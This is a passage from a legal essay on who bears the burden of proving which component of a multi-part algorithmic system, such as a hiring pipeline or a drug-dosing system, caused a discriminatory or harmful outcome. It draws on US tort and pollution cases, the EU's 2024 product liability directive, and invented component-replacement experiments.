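Claimants would not need the exception if the software counted as a single practice from the start. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), law professors Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler argue that it does. They think disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than the human decision-makers it originally addressed. They compare the Workday case with *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court barred about 1.5 million women from suing as a class because thousands of managers had made pay and promotion decisions in their own ways. An algorithm replaces those separate judgments with one process.

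Their argument rests on three properties of algorithms. An algorithm is consistent, because it applies the same criteria to every input. It is replicable, because an expert can rerun it with altered inputs. It is also "flat", meaning it is one fixed process, without the competing motives, habits and moods that affect a manager.

Decisions are most consistent within one version of one model with fixed settings. A hiring product may change several times a year, and Workday says its customers configure the features themselves. The plaintiffs allege that one of its tools learns from each employer's existing workforce. If so, the same résumé could get different scores at two companies. Language models' outputs also vary randomly. Kim and Eisler acknowledge this but argue that overall patterns remain stable, citing a study that found consistent racial and gender disparities when language models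 evaluated about 361,000 résumés over 500 rounds. That supports using statistics for a disparate-impact claim, which concerns a group, but is less helpful for explaining why the system rejected one applicant on a particular day.

Their strongest point is that a scoring model can be rerun, unlike the managers' decisions at Lufkin. By rerunning the model, an expert can measure its effect directly and test whether a less harmful version would work as well. But the expert needs the version that was in use at the time, with its settings and the inputs it received from other components, and still can't rerun the recruiter's decisions.

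Replicability also affects the exception in a way that Kim and Eisler do not discuss. An employer can cite the same reruns as proof that its system is capable of separation, just as Cintas benefited from its written steps. The claimant would then have to show the effect of each component. If the reruns showed instead that the scoring model's effect depended on what the parser passed to it, the claimant would have much better evidence of inseparability than Davis had. Access to the system could therefore help a claimant either way.

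Flatness is a less convincing description of what happens inside a model. A model can have several overlapping mechanisms, as GPT-2's backup heads show. But Kim and Eisler are right that this usually doesn't matter for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The claimant has to show how the employer's practice affects a group, and can do that by comparing a model's inputs and outputs. If an employer uses one scoring model to reject people, the model is a good candidate for a particular practice, and the claimant doesn't have to identify which neuron is responsible.

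The difficulty returns when there is more than one model. Kim and Eisler concede that even a claimant who suspects automated screening cannot see which algorithm handles intake screening, résumé parsing or final scoring. They describe this as a lack of information rather than a defect in the law. That seems correct when the components are separable, since someone with full access could measure each one and challenge whichever caused the disparity.

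Better information would not solve the problem when components interact. In the earlier example, a scoring model and an assistant were fair separately but not together. Complete records would reveal the disparity, but they would also show that each component's own rejection rates were equal. The claimant could not use the exception because the example concerns age. She would have to argue that each component was a but-for cause of the gap, unless the court accepted the chain as one practice.

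Kim and Eisler could answer that the chain is itself an algorithm. They define an algorithm as a set of instructions that turns an input into an output without further judgment, and a parser connected to a scoring model fits that definition as well as either does alone. This approach would suit a package that one vendor sells and employers switch on as a unit. It fits less well when an employer buys the parts from different companies and chooses how to combine them, and the definition does not apply once a recruiter has to exercise judgment. A court that followed Boggs might also object that an automated chain is a decision process, which the statute distinguishes from a practice.

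Pauline Kim, another law professor, took a less optimistic view in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017). According to Kim and Eisler's summary, she called disparate-impact doctrine "a poor fit" for algorithmic employment decisions because the elements of a claim do not match data-driven systems well. The mismatch may involve both the requirement to identify a practice and the employer's defense. Developers often train a hiring model to predict some measure of job performance. If its scores correlate with that measure, the employer can cite the correlation as proof that the model is job-related, even when nobody can say why a long career lowers the score.

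Kim and Eisler expect the opposite, that an employer will struggle to justify a model it can't explain. Either view could prove right, because the defense would be easy if judges accept a correlation as sufficient and hard if they demand a reason for each important factor. The disagreement may be smaller over the claimant's last chance to win, which is to propose a less harmful alternative. On that point, Kim and Eisler rely on a 2024 article coauthored by Pauline Kim, which argues that developers can often find several models of similar accuracy, some less discriminatory than others.

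To help claimants discover disparities, Kim and Eisler propose letting testers sue after submitting fictitious applications, requiring employers to report results by protected group, and letting regulators audit those results. The reports and audits would reveal a gap in the output of a whole system but not which component caused it, particularly since the audits would cover aggregate results and leave out source code. Testers could learn a little more by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in graduation year, but they too would see only the final response. With such evidence, a claimant could prove a disparity as large as the one at Cintas and still lose for the same reason Davis did.

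## Who should have to show that the parts can be separated

When nobody can tell whether a system's parts can be separated, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. There are at least four ways to assign that burden. In the table, "operator" means the company that uses the system, such as the employer in the hiring example.

| Rule | What the claimant has to show | What the operator has to show | Who loses if nobody can separate the parts |
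|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant isolates | A particular part caused the harm | Nothing about separation | Claimant |
| Claimant isolates or proves inseparability | A particular part caused the harm, or the parts can't be separated and the whole caused it | Nothing, unless it wants to clear a part | Claimant, unless she can prove that separation is impossible |
| Operator separates | The whole system caused the harm | Which parts caused it, if it wants to limit its liability | Operator |
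| Court presumes | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The presumption is wrong | Operator, once the claimant has shown that much |

American employment law has used only the first two rules, the first in *Wards Cove* and the second in the 1991 Act. The vetoed 1990 bill would have come closer to the third. The other two rules come from accident and pollution law in the United States and product liability law in Europe.

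### Defendants who have to separate their own contributions

Charles Summers went quail hunting in 1945 with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. Both companions fired at a bird in his direction, and one pellet hit his eye and another his lip. Both men had 12-gauge shotguns loaded with the same size of shot, and the trial court could not determine whose pellet had hit the eye, the injury that accounted for most of the damages. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court held each man liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he had not caused it.

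The eye injury came from only one gun, so the causes were separable in fact, but the evidence didn't show which gun it was. The court shifted the burden because both hunters had been negligent and because defendants are ordinarily better placed to show what happened. The first reason is the better justification. The second doesn't fit the case well, because nothing suggests that either hunter could tell the pellets apart.

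The argument about evidence is stronger in the California Supreme Court's *Ybarra v. Spangard*, decided four years earlier. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed under anesthetic and woke with pain in his shoulder that developed into paralysis. He sued the surgeon, the anesthetist, the hospital's owner and others. The defendants objected that he had not identified the person or the instrument that injured him. The court replied that everyone who had controlled his body or the instruments had a "burden of initial explanation". This is lighter than the burden in *Summers*, and the court expected some defendants might clear themselves at trial. The court called a modern hospital a "highly integrated system of activities" and thought the number of people involved was a reason to reconsider the usual rule rather than leave the patient without compensation.

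Like Ybarra, a rejected job applicant couldn't see what the several parties involved did. But when a healthy shoulder becomes paralyzed during an appendectomy, someone has usually been negligent, whereas most job applications fail without anyone doing wrong. The applicant therefore needs evidence beyond the rejection itself, such as rejection rates by group, before it is fair to ask the employer for an explanation.

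Later authorities limited the *Summers* rule. In *Durr v. Jewitt*, the California Court of Appeal declined to extend it, describing the hunters in *Summers* as "clearly culpable". Under the American Law Institute's third Restatement of torts, an influential summary of American tort law, the burden shifts only if the claimant sues all the actors and proves that each one's wrongful conduct exposed her to a risk and that at least one of them caused her harm. It must also be unreasonable to expect her to prove which one did.

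A related rule applies when several defendants certainly contributed to a harm but nobody knows how much each one did. Gordon Pang had permanent back injuries after three accidents with three different defendants. In *Pang v. Minch* (1990), the Ohio Supreme Court adopted section 433B(2) of the second Restatement, under which a defendant who wants to pay for only part of a harm has to prove how to divide it. Pang first had to prove that each defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in his injury. The court reasoned that any hardship from missing evidence should then fall on a proven wrongdoer instead of an innocent victim. It also distinguished an indivisible harm from an indivisible cause, since Pang's back injury was a single harm even though it came from three clearly separate accidents.

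### Nine percent of a polluted site

These cases involved negligence, but a party that did nothing careless may also have to show that the parts can be separated. CERCLA, a 1980 federal law on hazardous waste, makes owners of polluted land liable regardless of fault. Brown & Bryant, a chemical distributor, began storing pesticides on 3.8 acres in Arvin, California, in 1960. In 1975 it expanded onto 0.9 acres that belonged to two railroads. Chemicals leaked into the soil and groundwater throughout its 28 years of operation. The company was insolvent by 1989, and state and federal agencies had spent more than $8 million on the site by 1998.

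In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009), everyone accepted that the railroads had to prove a reasonable basis for dividing the harm, or else pay for all of it. Yet the railroads had denied all responsibility and offered no division. The trial judge worked one out himself from the railroads' share of the land, the proportion of the time that the distributor had leased it, and the share of the pollution that came from the chemicals spilled there:

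0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 6 percent

He then allowed for an error of up to 50 percent and set their share at 9 percent. The appeals court thought the evidence was insufficient. The Supreme Court accepted the 9 percent, in an opinion by Justice Stevens, who had dissented in *Wards Cove*. Justice Ginsburg dissented, partly because neither side had proposed the calculation and the government had never had a chance to respond to it.

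Walter Mugdan wrote about this formula in *The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic* (2010). One problem is that the shares it produces don't add up to 100 percent. If only land and time are counted, the formula gives the railroads 0.19 × 0.45, or about 9 percent, and the distributor's own land 0.81 × 1, or 81 percent, which leaves 10 percent of the pollution unassigned. Multiplying each parcel's acres by its years in use, then dividing by the total for both, gives the railroads about 10 percent and leaves nothing unassigned. The difference is small here, and the trial judge had found that spills on the railroads' land contributed no more than 10 percent of the contamination. But even the second calculation assumes that an acre used for a year does the same damage anywhere on the site.

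The decision shows that a defendant can meet the burden fairly easily if a court accepts rough estimates. In software, a similar estimate might divide the harm equally among components, so a vendor that supplied one of sixteen would be responsible for about 6 percent of the harm, whatever its component did. However, courts did not generally relax the rule after 2009. Brady (2014) found in *CERCLA Apportionment Following Burlington Northern* that holding each polluter liable for the whole cleanup "still thrives".

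### A presumption for defective products in Europe

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. According to its corrected text, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the 1985 law. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law by 9 December. Germany's parliament did so in October, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria had not done so by 4 December, when Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung* that consultation on a draft had ended in November but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

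Suppose a hospital uses a dosing system in which a parser reads a patient's weight from the medical record and a model recommends how much of a drug to give. A patient receives too much and is injured. Under Article 10, she normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Several provisions can help her:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
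- If she establishes a defect and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the court has to presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what she can't prove is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the compliance service DataGuidance, the patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works.

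How much the last presumption helps a claimant depends on what "likely" means, and the directive's list of definitions does not include the word. An American civil claimant ordinarily has to show only that causation is more likely than not, so if "likely" meant the same thing, the presumption would add nothing in an American court. It would help more in a country whose courts usually demand greater certainty. As Nicolas observes, courts will have to settle much of this in their first decisions.

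The patient may not need to separate the parser from the model. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of the dosing system liable for a defective component that it integrated, so she can treat the system as one product. Which part failed matters again if the hospital bought the parser and the model separately and connected them itself. Even then, the hospital might count as a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

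None of this would help the rejected job applicants. The directive covers death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property, and loss of private data, and it covers lost income only if the loss results from one of these. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses a customer's money. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

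### A system with sixteen components

The four rules matter most when a system has many parts, because the parties differ so much in what they can test. In an invented example, an employer's system has sixteen software components and recommends 60 percent of men for interview but only 40 percent of women. This 20-point gap disappears if an engineer replaces all sixteen components with harmless substitutes. Running last year's applications through the system again costs $40 each time.

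Three components cause the gap, although nobody knows this yet. The scoring model and the assistant both mark down career breaks. Either one alone produces 12 points of the gap, and so do both together. A filter that penalizes part-time work independently adds another 8 points. The other thirteen components have no effect.

| Test | Runs | Cost | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Replace each component alone | 16 | $640 | Replacing the filter cuts the gap to 12. Nothing else changes it |
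| Replace all sixteen, then restore each alone | 16 | $640 | The scoring model and the assistant each produce 12 points, and the filter 8 |
| Replace every pair | 120 | $4,800 | Replacing the scoring model and the assistant together cuts the gap to 8 |
| Run every possible combination | 65,536 | $2,621,440 | The effect of each component in every setting |

An employer that ran only the first test could report that the filter was the only harmful component. A court should be suspicious of that report, because removing the filter eliminates 8 points and leaves 12 with no apparent cause. Restoring the components one at a time reveals the other two harmful components. The first three tests take 154 runs and cost $6,160, including one run of the intact system and one with every component replaced. Running every combination costs more than 400 times as much.

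The pair tests can find causes that both single tests miss. Suppose harm occurs whenever components A and B are both present, or C and D are. Replacing any one component leaves at least one pair intact, so the harm continues, and restoring any one alone causes no harm. The engineer discovers the arrangement by replacing A and C together, which breaks both pairs and stops the harm. The pair tests can still miss more complicated arrangements, and testing every set of three would take another 560 runs. No practical set of tests can rule out every possibility, but rerunning the system with larger groups of components replaced at random can show whether the results so far predict what happens.

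What a party can test depends on its access to the system:

| | Claimant with only outputs | Claimant with discovery | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the overall gap | If she can obtain results for men and women | Yes | Yes |
| Follow an application through the system | No | If the employer kept records | If it kept records |
| Replace or restore single components | No | Only with access to a working copy | Yes, for components it can rerun |
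| Test pairs | No | Only with access to a working copy | Yes, for components it can rerun |
| Run every combination | No | Too expensive in practice | Possible but expensive |

A claimant who has only outputs, even from matched résumés, sees one of the 65,536 combinations of components, the one with all of them in place. Through discovery she gets the messages that passed between components, and perhaps their scores, but these also come from the intact system unless the employer switched a component off at some point. Her expert has to run the software to learn what would have happened without the scoring model.

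If the claimant had to isolate the responsible part, she would lose if she had only the system's outputs. If she obtained a working copy and her expert replaced only one component at a time, she could challenge the filter but would miss the cause of the other 12 points. The 1991 exception would help her only if she could show that the scoring model and the assistant were inseparable, and she may not be able to run the tests needed to show that. If the operator had to separate the parts instead, the employer could spend about $6,000, clear thirteen components and defend the remaining three.

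### Whether the operator should bear the burden

The most common argument for placing the burden on the operator is that the operator holds the evidence. In its text of the directive, the Council of the EU (2024) cites the difficulty injured people have had gathering evidence as products become more complex. The directive also states that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person" (National Law Review).

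Justice White relied on discovery to close this gap, but the results of a replay don't exist until someone runs it. A court could address much of this objection by giving the claimant's expert access to the system, though the claimant would still have to pay the expert and persuade the judge that the access was necessary.

A better reply is that the operator may not have the evidence either. If an outside vendor hosts the assistant and has since replaced it with a newer version, neither the employer nor the claimant can rerun last year's applications. But the employer could have bargained for access before buying the assistant, whereas an applicant has no contract with the vendor and usually doesn't know the assistant exists.

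The argument from design places the burden on whoever assembled the system, because they decided which parts to combine, which messages to save and whether an engineer could later run the system with one part replaced. These choices are much easier to make while building a system than after a lawsuit begins. The argument is weaker against a small employer that switched on a finished package, because the vendor made most of the choices, and it then supports placing the burden on the vendor. The argument is also limited whoever bears the burden, because logging and replay can supply missing evidence but can't make interacting components separable.

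The rules may also affect how companies build systems. If claimants always have to isolate the harmful part, an operator benefits from mixing its steps together and keeping few records. The 1991 Act reduces this advantage, because a thoroughly mixed process makes the exception easier to invoke. Under that Act, the safest arrangement for an employer may be one like Cintas's, with clearly numbered steps whose effects on one another no outsider can measure. A duty to separate would reward operators for keeping good records and replaceable parts. The practical effect is uncertain, because cost and performance probably influence design more than the burden of proof does.

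An operator with a duty to separate the parts would instead be tempted to blame one whose maker can't pay. In the Arvin case, most of the pollution came from the insolvent distributor, so dividing liability left the government with a "substantial orphan share," according to the law firm Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009). A rule could prevent this by letting the operator clear harmless parts while keeping it responsible for harmful parts it bought from others.

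But shifting the burden of proof can make someone pay for harm they didn't cause. One of the two hunters probably had to, at least for the eye injury. If sixteen companies each supplied one component and only one component was harmful, holding every supplier liable until it cleared itself would threaten fifteen innocent companies. The conditions in the third Restatement exist partly to prevent this. A claimant could rarely meet them against sixteen suppliers, because she would have to prove that each one behaved wrongfully.

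The objection has less force against the operator. The employer combined the components and used the result to make its decisions, so it is responsible for the effects of both the scoring model and the assistant. It doesn't matter to the women it rejected which tool was at fault. The claimant should still have to prove that the whole system caused the disparity, so that the employer isn't liable for a gap with another cause, such as fewer women applicants having a license the job requires. In an employment case, an employer that had to answer for the whole system could also still argue that the system was job-related and necessary.

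The last objection is that developers often can't explain their own systems, as Anthropic's mixed results with attribution graphs showed. If an operator can't meet the burden of proof, it is in effect liable without any defense.

But no one has to explain how a component works to run the tests on the sixteen components. An engineer can replace the scoring model and measure the gap without knowing what a single neuron does. If the harm comes entirely from that model, the operator has isolated the part that matters for most legal purposes. When components interact, the operator will be unable to meet the burden, and someone has to bear the loss. The operator could have tested the combination before using it, and it can insure against the risk or stop using the system. A rejected applicant can do none of these things. The drawback is that some operators may abandon useful systems, possibly including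 some that treat people more fairly than the managers they replaced.

Under the European directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can remove this defense in some circumstances. A developer's own lack of understanding isn't enough to establish the defense. Discovering a defect is also easier than explaining it, since a tester could find that the dosing system recommends excessive doses for some patients without knowing why.

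These arguments favor requiring whoever assembled or operates the system to show that its parts can be separated, once the claimant has shown that the system as a whole caused the harm. They give much less support to making each supplier prove its innocence to the claimant.

### What an operator's evidence should contain

If the operator has the burden, a court also needs to know what evidence would meet it. The estimate in the Arvin case was crude partly because nobody could rerun 28 years of chemical spills. An operator that can rerun its software should have to produce a better estimate. The three requirements below are inferred from the experiments and cases already described, and are not an existing legal test.

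The first is an intervention. The operator should run the version of the system that made the disputed decisions on the same cases, with the component changed, and measure the harm directly. Neither a log nor an account of what each component was designed to do is enough on its own. Even the better methods for reading logs often identify the wrong step. The operator should test in both directions, by replacing the component in the full system and by restoring it after the others have been replaced. In the sixteen-component example, testing only in the full system would wrongly clear the assistant.

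The operator also has to test for interactions. It should replace the suspected component together with each of the others, and test a random sample of larger combinations. The separate effects should then closely predict the combined ones, though how closely depends on what the operator wants to prove. If it claims a component contributed 1 point of a 20-point gap, an unexplained interaction of 5 points makes the claim unreliable, but the same interaction matters less if the component contributed 15. Interactions can also cancel out in the totals, so the operator should report results for individual people as well as for groups.

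Finally, the result should be stable across different substitutes. As with ablation inside a model, the choice of substitute can change the finding. An operator could make its scoring model look harmless by comparing it with a substitute that has the same fault. The operator should therefore try several reasonable substitutes, such as the previous version, a corrected version and another company's product, and explain any differences in the results. For components whose output varies randomly, it should repeat each run.

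An operator could still choose its tests after seeing which ones helped. Its evidence would be more persuasive if it stated the substitutes and the acceptable size of an interaction in advance, then let the claimant's expert repeat the runs. The recruiter is harder to test. The employer could ask recruiters to judge a sample of old applications with and without the assistant's notes, but people may behave differently when they know they are being studied. Evidence about the recruiter will therefore be weaker, and the operator should not use precise results for its software to imply that it has separated the whole process.

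A showing that fails one of these requirements can still narrow a case. If the scoring model and the assistant can be separated from the rest of the system but not from each other, the operator could answer for the two together and clear the other components.

### How suppliers divide the burden among themselves

The companies that supplied the parts also have to decide who finally pays. The court in *Summers* thought this should not delay the injured person's compensation, and left the wrongdoers to work out any division between themselves.

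The rules that the European Parliament and Council adopted follow the same plan. If several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 allows the injured person to recover all of it from any of them (joint and several liability). The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law. Neither a contract between the companies nor an outsider's role in causing the damage can reduce what any of them owes the injured person.

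Suppose the patient is owed €300,000 in damages and three companies are liable in equal shares, but one is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability she can collect the full amount, and the two solvent companies pay €150,000 each if they split the bankrupt company's share equally. If each company owed only its own share, she would receive €200,000. The choice of rule determines who bears the risk that a company can't pay, even if everyone agrees about what each part did.

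A company that makes only a component is liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. It can avoid liability by proving that the fault lies in the product's design or in the instructions it received from the product's manufacturer. Suppose the parser reports weight in pounds and the dosing model expects kilograms, each as its documentation states. The model would treat 150 pounds as 150 kilograms and, if dose is proportional to weight, recommend about 2.2 times the right dose. Neither component is defective by itself. The fault lies in how the manufacturer connected them, so the manufacturer would probably have to pay all the damages without contribution from its suppliers. This seems right, because only the manufacturer was in a position to check both documents.

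Under the directive, a company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially changes someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. It can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part its change didn't affect. A vendor that fine-tunes another company's model could find this hard to prove, because fine-tuning can alter behavior on topics unrelated to the training data, as happened with the models trained on insecure code.

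Under a special rule for small software companies, a manufacturer that uses such a company's component can agree in the contract not to seek any contribution from it if the component is defective. The patient loses nothing, since the manufacturer still owes her the full amount. But a supplier with such a contract has less financial reason to find faults in its component, so the manufacturer has to test it more carefully.

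When components are redundant, each supplier can argue that its own component made no difference. In the sixteen-component example, the maker of the scoring model can truthfully say that replacing its product alone leaves the gap at 20 points, and the maker of the assistant can say the same. If a court accepted both arguments, neither company would pay for the 12 points they cause together. The *Summers* court warned of a similar result when evidence is missing: "If one can escape the other may also and plaintiff is remediless."

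Shapley values suit this dispute because the companies need to divide a known total. The filter gets 8 points, and the scoring model and the assistant get 6 each. If the companies shared a $100,000 liability in those proportions, the filter's maker would pay $40,000 and the other two $30,000 each. American law can accommodate this kind of division. In a footnote to the Arvin decision, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that a defendant has to base apportionment on evidence about the harm, but that courts can consider fairness when liable parties seek contributions from one another. A judge might therefore also consider whether one supplier had warned the employer about career breaks and another had concealed the problem.

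Full liability can be harsh on a supplier whose part contributed very little. The court in *In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether Litigation*, a case about a gasoline additive, discussed ten manufacturers that had each supplied a tenth of the gasoline in a leaking tank. It thought each should pay only its own share, because making one of many small contributors pay for everything can be unjust. This works for gasoline because people can measure how much each company supplied, and a gallon from one company is much like a gallon from another. Software components have no comparable unit, so a supplier that wants to pay only a small share needs the same kind of tests as the operator.

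The supplier usually can't run those tests alone. The makers of the scoring model and the assistant don't have copies of each other's products, so neither can discover that the two are redundant. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview with the European legislator Brando Benifei, still has the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of AI suppliers as one of its main subjects. Contracts could reduce this difficulty by requiring each supplier to keep the versions it has sold, provide a working copy after an incident, and take part in joint tests. Without such terms, the operator may be held responsible for a combination it can no longer rerun, and then have to ask its suppliers to contribute without evidence of what their parts did.
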